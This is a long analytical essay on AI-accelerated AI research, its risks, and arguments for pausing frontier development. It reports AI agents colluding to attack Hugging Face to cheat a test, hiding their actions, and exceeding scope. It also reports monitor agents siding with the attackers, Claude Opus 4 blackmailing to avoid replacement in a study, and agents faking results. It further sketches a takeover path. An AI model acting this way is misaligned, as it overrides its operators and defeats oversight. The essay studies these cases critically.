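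Overall, the evidence suggests that AI sped up research at some leading companies in 2026, perhaps about twofold. That is much less than one might expect from the eightfold and 52-fold figures.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula explains most of the difference. Suppose AI makes a share f of research work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. Then research as a whole speeds up by:

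1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work on a 100-day project ten times faster, that part shrinks from 80 days to 8. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 28 days, an overall speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, those 20 days would limit the speedup to five times.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
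| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work about 2.7 times faster, it could transform the researcher's day but would only double the speed of progress. The remaining human work deserves close attention because raising the share of work that AI does ten times faster from 80% to 95% helps more than making the original 80% instant. In the 28-day project, people spend 20 days, or 71% of the time, on the part that AI can't speed up.

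The formula can overestimate or underestimate how much researchers gain from AI. It assumes that they keep doing the same mix of work. Turing Post points out that when AI makes code easier to produce, experiments become worthwhile that nobody would have bothered with before, so researchers may gain more than the formula predicts. They may also gain less, because AI can add to the slow part of the work, as it has with code review at Anthropic.

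### When progress would accelerate by itself

A company whose research becomes 3.6 times faster will keep speeding up only if each improvement brings the next one sooner.

The simplest case is a company whose AI models do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Say that software efficiency is the amount of AI work the company gets out of each chip. When it doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. But people tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling will probably take more research than the last. If it takes k times as much, then:

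time for the next doubling = (k / 2) × time for the last doubling

Progress accelerates by itself if k is less than 2, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes less than a doubling of research effort. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With k = 1.5, the next ones take 9 months, then about 7, then about 5. With k = 2, every doubling takes 12 months. With k = 3, the next ones take 18 months, then 27, and progress soon becomes very slow. For k = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within four years, which is impossible because no program can get unlimited work out of a chip. How far off that limit is can't be calculated from the formula.

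Nobody has measured k for a company like this, since none exists, but economists have measured something similar in other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over some 21 doublings, that comes to about 15% more effort per doubling, or k = 1.15. For the US economy as a whole, the same study implies a k far above 2.

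Evidence from software is mixed. Epoch AI researchers' 2024 estimate for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good development records, works out to a k of about 2.3. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a central guess for AI software equivalent to a k of 1.8, with a range from 1.2 to 5.7 that includes both an explosion and a fizzle. Experts at a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) also disagreed about whether automation would lead to rapid acceleration or amount to a mundane extension of existing tools.

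For the next few years, though, it may not matter so much whether k is above or below 2. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If full automation at first made research four times as fast, the next halving would take two months. Six halvings, a 64-fold gain in efficiency, would then take about nine months with k = 1.8 and about a year and a half with k = 2.3, compared with four years at the old pace. So even if k is above 2, replacing human researchers with a much larger AI workforce could produce several years of progress in a short time before progress slows.

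All of this assumes that people are no longer a bottleneck. If a fifth of the work still needs people and gets no faster, research can be at most five times as fast, however good the AI gets. The rise in the share of work that Claude leads therefore matters more than any increase in how fast it writes code.

### Chips and experiments

The calculation also leaves out experiments. Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a promising idea works, and that takes chips. The AI systems doing research also run on chips. If a company doubles its number of ideas without getting more compute, it has half as much to test each one.

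Pachocki thinks better algorithms tend to come with access to more compute. One reason may be that some of the best ideas only help at large scale, so a small experiment could easily miss them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

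An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is already scarce. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Compute for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers quickly moved to other models, making up for about 85% of the drop. Evidently they had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

It is unclear how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this with two models, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Research labour could replace compute fairly well in the first model, but not in the second, which accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with frontier AI models. A rapid acceleration on existing chips is possible under the first result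 and mostly ruled out under the second.

AI can ease the shortage by reducing the compute that experiments need. In a passage that Willison quoted in November, Anthropic says that efficiency gains it calls compute multipliers "build on each other". If each one gave the company 20% more from its chips, ten would give it about six times as much. Anthropic expects Claude to discover such multipliers entirely on its own. The 52-fold speedup shows that AI can be very good at finding efficiency gains, but it depended on starting code with a lot of room for improvement. The code for a billion-dollar training run is less likely to have that much room.

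Limited compute will probably keep progress much slower than one would expect from the number of AI researchers alone. More chips would help, but companies need years to build the factories and power plants for them. If AI took over all of the research, the speed of progress would depend mainly on compute and on how efficiently AI used it, which is one argument for capping compute. A waiting period would instead delay the newest model's use in the research.

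## What evidence is there that current systems are dangerous?

Faster AI research is a safety problem only if the resulting models can do serious harm. Records of past harm prove that people have suffered, but they may be a poor guide to what a much stronger model could do. Tests show what a model can do when asked, but not whether an attacker would succeed outside the test. When a model pursues something its developers didn't want, that is evidence that harm can happen without anyone intending it, provided the cause is the model and not just a badly designed test. The only evidence about systems that don't exist yet is expert judgement.

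### Crime and abuse

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later, it reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and the hackers got into a few of their targets. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding were invalid, which made extra work for the hackers.

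These cases show that criminals and spies use AI and that it can replace much of their labour. They don't show how much crime AI has added, because extortion existed long before chatbots. The record is also incomplete, because Anthropic can monitor only its own customers and nobody can monitor criminals who run open models on their own computers.

Sexual abuse is a clearer case of added harm. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The totals are approximate because the group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, but nobody could have made fake images of real people on this scale by hand. This is strong evidence that AI companies sometimes release harmful products, but it does little to support limiting frontier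 research, because a pause would leave existing image generators in use.

### Jobs

AI can put people out of work even when it does exactly what its users want. Axios reported in January 2026 that Amodei expects it to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Economists have measured much smaller effects. The survey of executives and the Danish payroll study found little or no effect.

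The main evidence of an early effect on employment concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses American payroll records. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar drop. This is what we would expect if AI were taking over the routine work that firms give to beginners. But interest rates also rose in 2022, and software companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, which would hurt junior programmers too. The study adjusts for problems that affect a whole firm, but not for a firm's decision to stop hiring beginners for some other reason.

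In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the US labour market as a whole. This is compatible with the 13% fall in employment among the affected young workers. If they make up 2% of the workforce, that fall reduces total employment by only about a quarter of a percent. Both findings predate agents that can finish whole freelance projects, so they can't rule out Amodei's forecast.

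### Biological weapons

The worry about biology is that a model could help someone with little training as much as an expert would. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of difficult questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model answered 44%.

Laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted virology-related laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

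The trial is better evidence about real attacks than exam questions are, because it measured what people managed to do. Its results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much less so about today's, which can guide a person through far longer projects. The trial is also weak evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who may gain more from expert advice than novices do. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the risks of hacking. He sees internal test results that outsiders don't, but this was a forecast rather than a report of an attack.

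### Breaking codes and finding flaws

The evidence is stronger for hacking, where researchers can run an attack and see whether it works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it. It had survived two years of expert review. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of breaking the scheme from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

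The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on project management. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, a day after Anthropic published the attack.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did no damage. Reviewers are supposed to find such flaws before a standard comes into use, and human researchers had broken other candidates in the same way. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A person reached similar results later the same week. Anthropic had sent its attack to the designers in June, so the AI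 was probably only weeks ahead of human researchers. But that lead is enough for an attacker who keeps the discovery secret, and a government can easily afford $100,000.

A flaw in software that people already use is more dangerous. On 21 October, the security company Wiz announced that it had used OpenAI's technology to find severe flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. The flaws could let attackers take over a server and steal its data. NPR's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program* (2026) credits AI with helping to prevent a global crisis. But the repair was disruptive. Governments and other organisations in Europe and the United States took websites offline while they installed the fix, as did banks in Japan, according to AsiaOne's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (2026).

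Attackers were already trying to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). They soon made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed by 22 October (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy targets. By then, one security company had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

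News of a breach soon undercut the reassuring reports. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and a network connected to the US government. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes how the security industry was still debating in December whether it had overreacted.

Both sides can cite this episode. AI helped defenders find the flaws and warn everyone, and the mass break-ins people feared had not happened by the end of the first week. But attackers can look for flaws with similar models, and they need only one unpatched server. The volunteers and small teams who maintain much of the world's software may also be unable to keep up. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about one bug for two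 years, so finding it wasn't the bottleneck. Better AI would make the situation safer if it wrote and tested repairs, but more dangerous if it only found more bugs.

More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, warned in August that the world has a "limited window" to prepare for much more widespread and sophisticated attacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Some of these companies sell the models that attackers would use and some sell protection against attacks, but the PHP episode makes the warning hard to dismiss.

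### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability teamed up without permission and attacked Hugging Face in an effort to cheat (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). Because nobody had told them to attack the company, the incident is evidence of unintended aims as well as dangerous abilities. People disagree strongly about what follows from it.

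Amodei grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over a large part of the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Ajeya Cotra, one of three outsiders who investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, goes further. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that altered a test or looked up the answers. In this attack, more than a thousand agents cooperated on long projects and tried to hide what they were doing. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that the operation could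 then recruit newer models as the company gave them more of its work.

"Halfway" is a subjective impression, and Cotra's path to a takeover has several steps that could fail. The company would have to miss the hidden operation for a long time while giving it more and more computing power, and governments would have to become dependent on the same systems. Amodei's forecast is easier to check because its deadline is September 2027. But it assumes that the agents' behaviour and the safeguards around them stay about as bad as they were in July, and OpenAI has since promised stricter isolation.

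Other experts attribute the incident to OpenAI's carelessness. To measure its models' full abilities, the company had weakened their usual refusal to help with hacking. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denied that the system had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Stephen Casper of Harvard thought that OpenAI had not isolated or monitored the agents well. Both spoke to *Scientific American* for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, which appeared before the August investigations revealed the scale of the attack.

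Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She thinks that describing models as having their own intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its products are. The computer scientist Cal Newport also thinks the system was a coding tool that, without its usual guardrails, did what the test called for. OpenAI's own report supports much of the criticism. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

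OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. CyberScoop reported that an automated reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are the best reasons to think that ordinary users face much less danger than the incident suggests. But even a reduction that large can leave many attacks if a company runs enough agents. Suppose agents attack an outside company in 1 of every 100 tasks where doing so would help them succeed, and safeguards cut that to 1 in 10,000. A million such tasks would still produce 100 attacks. An attack wouldn't help with most tasks, so the real number could be far lower, but nobody outside the company running the agents can calculate it.

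The critics are probably right that OpenAI could have prevented this attack. Its failure to do so explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve the task. One agent acknowledged in its messages that such an attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were already doing it. Only a handful of about 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

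The agents plausibly learned this behavior in training, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating sometimes fools the scorer. They did not need to want power or survival to behave this way. Some accepted experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or end their runs, which is evidence against the idea that they were trying to preserve themselves. This is still worrying, because a group is harder to stop when its members sacrifice themselves for a shared goal.

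Anthropic and Meta have also reported similar but less severe incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. These cases show that the behaviour recurs, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many times people ran such agents. The METR and Redwood investigators doubt that better security controls alone will prevent the behaviour as agents become more capable (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)).

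Before 2026, much of the evidence of unintended aims came from scenarios researchers had invented. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), for example, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Critics objected that the researchers had left the model few other options and that it may have recognised a test. In a variant where the model first considered whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it decided it was being tested. So the artificial setting may have made the model look better than it otherwise would. Such experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in normal use. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence because nobody had designed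 the test to provoke it.

Investigators may also have an incomplete picture of what happened. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with far more text than they could read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. Some of those agents sided with the attackers. One treated an action as less serious because the attacker had "approval from the board", but this "board" was the message board where the attacking agents were plotting. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, concludes that AI is not yet good enough to keep other AI in check. The small team and short time made this a harsh test, and a specialised monitor might do better. Even so, the agents' errors are a serious problem for anyone who plans to let AI models supervise each other, as companies increasingly do.

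The incident is good evidence that current training produces agents that sometimes break rules they understand, but weak evidence that these agents have lasting goals of their own. Even without such goals, they could do serious damage if they are capable enough and have access to real systems.

### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers think future systems could be catastrophic. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Random groups of respondents saw different versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

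| What respondents gave the probability of | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the probability in the second row can't be higher than in the first. Yet its median is twice as high, probably because the wording brought a particular story to mind. This inconsistency shows that the estimates are not very precise.

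Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Knowing how to build neural networks also doesn't make someone good at predicting how companies, armies and governments will use them. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a record of past outcomes, as forecasters can with the weather. The respondents also hadn't seen the models of 2026 when they answered.

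More discussion doesn't seem to reduce disagreement about the risk much. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament with 169 people. About half were experts on various threats, and half were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. After months of exchanging arguments, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

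The superforecasters' record might be a reason to trust them more, but both they and the experts underestimated AI progress in mathematics. The tournament also asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. This doesn't prove that the superforecasters underestimated the risk of extinction, but it is a good reason not to take much comfort from their low estimates.

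## Would slower progress make AI safer?

Many people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously want AI to advance more slowly, so that safety research can catch up. They assume that safety work takes calendar time, that capabilities are growing faster than safety, that a slowdown would hold back capabilities more than safety, and that people would use the extra time well. If any of these assumptions is false, slowing down does little to make AI safer.

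### Why safety research needs time

In March 2026 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a long defence of slowing down that also covers most of the problems with it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. He argues that at each stage of AI development, people have to learn enough to make the next stage safe before it arrives. He expects AI models to do much of this research, because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, but the models will need time too.

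Adding staff can speed up only some safety work. Fifty people can look for flaws in a model faster than five, but an auditor who wants to see how agents behave over three months of real use has to wait three months. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an online essay, asks whether safety needs 10 to 30 years of research that people can't do in parallel. If it does, hiring more researchers won't help much, and a slowdown of a year or two will be far too short.

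METR's difficulties this year show how safety work can fall behind. In June it could not reliably measure OpenAI's best model, and in November it published an update with much longer tasks. At the present growth rate, the tasks that models can finish become about 2.6 times as long in five months. METR caught up, but measuring a model's abilities is easier than making the model safe.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects the gap to widen. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he points out that slow human work used to leave "buffers" between new models, when researchers could probe each one and develop better alignment methods. As AI takes over the work, the buffers shrink. Hammond fitted a straight line to release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. In early December no company was close to that rate, at least in public, so the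 forecast looks far too high, but the worry about buffers doesn't depend on it.

A slowdown helps only if it holds back capabilities more than safety. Say that safety researchers need S months to prepare for a dangerous model, and developers need T months to build it. A slowdown reduces safety research to a fraction s of its old speed, and capabilities research to a fraction c. The preparations are ready in time if:

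S / s ≤ T / c

Suppose safety research needs 12 months (S = 12) and the dangerous model is 8 months away (T = 8), so safety research finishes four months late. Halving the speed of capabilities research delays the model to month 16. If safety research continues at full speed, it finishes four months early. If it slows to three quarters speed, it finishes just in time. If it slows to half speed, it takes 24 months and finishes eight months late, so the slowdown hasn't helped.

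Safety research may be able to keep its speed if capabilities research slows. Anthropic used only about 6% of its research compute for safety in the July sample, so it could double that by cutting everything else by about 6%. Doubling the compute wouldn't double the progress, because good researchers and good ideas are scarce too. Still, a company can slow its capabilities work a little and do far more safety work than before.

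### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei used to think that people could influence how AI develops but not whether it does, writing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". In his September 2026 essay, he explains that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or do much lying, cheating or hacking, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

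Today's models have these faults, so researchers can study them directly. Amodei calls the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He also came to believe that spending more on safety would not be enough while AI kept speeding up its own development. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use AI. He wants companies to slow down together, so that none gives up a commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead.

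Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. His argument requires this claim because if the chance of disaster were fixed, waiting would only postpone the risk.

Amodei is only partly right about 2023. The models were poor subjects for alignment research, but the people who signed that year's letter also asked for auditors, regulators and a system for tracking compute, and work on those could have started without a capable model. In July 2026, employees of the AI companies were still asking the US government to help create the means of slowing down. Starting three years earlier could have been valuable, though a six-month pause would have been too short to finish much.

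Others think a year or two is too little now. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

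A year or two could be well worth having even if Lifland is right, because researchers usually solve the easiest problems first. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research. In his view, whether to continue a slowdown depends more on how fast the risk is falling than on how high it is. If a year of work lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, another year is probably a good idea. But if three more years only lower it to 14.9%, people are putting off the benefits of superintelligence for almost no gain in safety. Carlsmith's rough threshold for continuing is a fall of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which takes into account the deaths and other disasters that safe superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime.

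### Can safety research advance without stronger models?

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. She considers alignment and capabilities research almost inseparable, so she doubted that alignment research could flourish while capabilities research stopped. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and did small experiments, and in her view achieved very little. She expected a pause to recreate those conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because there would be no new experiments to refute them.

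People who do safety work at the frontier share some of this view. *The Checklist*, a plan for succeeding at AI safety, says the ability to do this work depends largely on access to frontier technology. It treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps the top priority for the early period, subject to strict safety conditions.

But a pause would not take existing models away. Researchers had almost nothing to experiment on before 2020, but if they stopped building today, they would still have GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They would also have a large backlog of material to study, such as the records of the Hugging Face attack that investigators had no time to read. Belrose and Amodei agree that alignment research needs capable models, which is why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and supports a slowdown now. Belrose's objection was strong when she made it, but better models have since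 weakened it.

Some safety research does depend on building more capable models. A method that works on today's models may fail on the next generation, and researchers sometimes can't find that out without building those models. For example, the method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models did not carry over cleanly to production-scale ones. In a long pause, researchers would eventually run out of useful experiments.

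This favours small steps, with time for safety research between them, over one long stop. Carlsmith similarly warns against imagining a single pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes as before. He would keep the limits in force at every new level of capability and let developers earn permission for the next step.

Critics of Belrose also say that much of what she counted as progress wasn't alignment. She had pointed to the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful, polite assistant, but this may teach the model to play a nicer character without changing its aims. The Hugging Face attack gives this objection some support, because at least one agent knowingly went beyond its task. But OpenAI had weakened the usual safeguards, so the attack doesn't prove that the training is superficial.

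### What happens when a pause ends

If governments pause large training runs but companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, the companies build up unused potential, called an overhang. When the pause ends, a developer can use all of it at once, and AI may become much more capable in a single jump.

If the compute available for training triples every year and better algorithms double what developers get out of it every eight months, then over a two-year pause, compute would grow 9-fold and algorithmic efficiency 8-fold. The first model after the pause could then have 72 times the effective compute of the last one before it.

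In this extreme case, the strongest models arrive when they would have anyway. The pause still gives researchers two years to study the older models, but nobody sees the versions in between, in which new faults might have shown up while they were still harmless. The public and the people who defend computer networks also get no chance to adapt gradually.

Less progress would probably accumulate during a real pause. Companies would have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need many to run existing models. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if fewer people work on them and have less compute for experiments. If compute grew by only 50% a year and efficiency by 40%, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.4 in two years. That is about eight months of progress at the old rate, so the two-year pause would delay the strongest models by about 16 months.

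Governments could also prevent the jump by raising the limit gradually and requiring tests at each step. When Belrose warned about a sudden jump, supporters of a moratorium replied that none of the actual proposals would lift every limit at once. She answered that she doubted governments would ever agree on lasting international limits. Both sides therefore accept that ending a pause abruptly is dangerous, but they disagree about whether politicians can avoid it.

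Some people cite the risk of overhangs as a reason to advance quickly now, so that less is left to release later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* asks for a higher standard of proof for such arguments, because capabilities research already has huge incentives behind it and few alignment researchers have time to rebut each new justification. The rule is sensible because a company that sells AI models will find it easy to believe that building a better one is good for safety.

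### Developers who keep going

A careful company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has said that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Belrose made the same point about countries.

Carlsmith describes two ways a developer can still slow down alone. It can "burn a lead" by using its head start for safety work. A company that is four months ahead can get about four months this way, but racing to build up the lead leaves everybody less time. Or it can drop out of the race, perhaps publishing safety research that others can use, but the danger from the remaining developers persists.

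Better algorithms also put a time limit on any pause that some developers ignore. Carlsmith uses Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for the compute that a given level of performance requires. A developer with a fraction r of the leader's compute would then match the paused leader after:

8 months × log₂(1 / r)

A developer with a tenth of the compute would have to wait about 27 months, and one with a hundredth would have to wait about 53. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would put the first wait between 17 and 47 months. AI that does its own research could shorten the wait, while a shortage of compute for experiments could lengthen it. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could use limits on compute to hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he seriously doubts it could do so for decades.

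None of this means that every developer has to race. Carlsmith gives an example with two rivals. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first builds superintelligence, 60% (from the first's point of view) if the second does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the second is racing, the first has good reason to race too. But if the second holds back, racing cuts humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 50%, so the first should race only if it thinks a world under its own leadership is worth more than 1.8 times (0.9 / 0.5) as much as a shared one.

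So either outcome can last, and each rival's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each rival does better by racing whatever the other does. But Carlsmith's reasoning fails if one rival doesn't believe in the danger, because that rival will race anyway.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went further in an August comment that thezvi quotes. He argued that it isn't rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab now, partly because each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei in September, which fits this argument a little, though neither stopped work.

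### Using the time well

Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the July letter, has given one of the more concrete lists of what to do if progress slows. He wants much better tools for seeing what happens inside a model, stronger controls on what models can do, and detailed outside investigations of incidents. He would also fund independent auditors and give them plenty of practice overseeing AI companies, put great effort into automating alignment research, and prepare the world for biological attacks. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at about 40%, though he calls his numbers very approximate.

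Governments could start paying for auditors and protection against epidemics now, without waiting for a slowdown. The rest of the list depends more on the companies, which have the models, the records and most of the compute. A company that slows its training could use what it saves for safety, but it could also use it to run more chatbots. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his own company was ahead of its competitors.

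A slowdown would probably achieve more if companies had to meet a definite standard before speeding up again. Without one, a company can wait three months and then resume without having learned anything. OpenAI's Pachocki seems to have such a standard in mind. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use the time to increase human intelligence first, because they think today's researchers aren't intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, because people would have to develop the methods, create more intelligent humans and then wait for them to do the research. That is much longer than he expects a pause to last. Copying a human brain into a computer might be faster, but he thinks scientists are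 still far from being able to do it, and fewer than 500 people are working on the problem directly.

### Pause now, or wait for better AI researchers?

Some people who want a pause would wait until AI reaches human level, meaning it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. They don't expect AI to be catastrophically dangerous before then, and human-level AI could do much of the safety research. If political support allows only one pause of a few years, pausing early could use up that chance while AI is still weak at research.

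Here is a simple way to compare the options. Assume that a pause would last equally long now or later, and that AI makes safety research twice as fast today and five times as fast at human level. Waiting then produces more safety research on average if:

chance of a later pause × 5 > chance of a pause now × 2

Waiting is better if a later pause is more than 40% as likely to happen as a pause now. If a pause now has a 10% chance, for example, a later one must have more than a 4% chance, after accounting for anything that might go badly wrong first. The factor of five is also generous, because it is the most that AI could speed up safety research if a fifth of the work still had to move at human speed.

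By contrast, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has argued for a pause as soon as possible. Earlier, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she had no strong view on whether to slow some AI research, and mainly objected that people were dismissing the idea without thinking about it. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, agrees that a pause should come as soon as possible and adds reasons to think that a later one is much less likely to happen.

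The main obstacle to pausing later is money. Human-level AI would be enormously profitable, so companies would lobby harder against stopping. A company that had planned to stop at the last moment would have to give up guaranteed profits to avoid a disaster that might not happen, and Dickens doubts that anyone could judge the risk rationally under that pressure. A later pause would also be harder to enforce, because someone in a garage with the latest model might be able to do research that used to take a team of PhDs. And by then AI might have changed society so much that a plan made today would no longer work.

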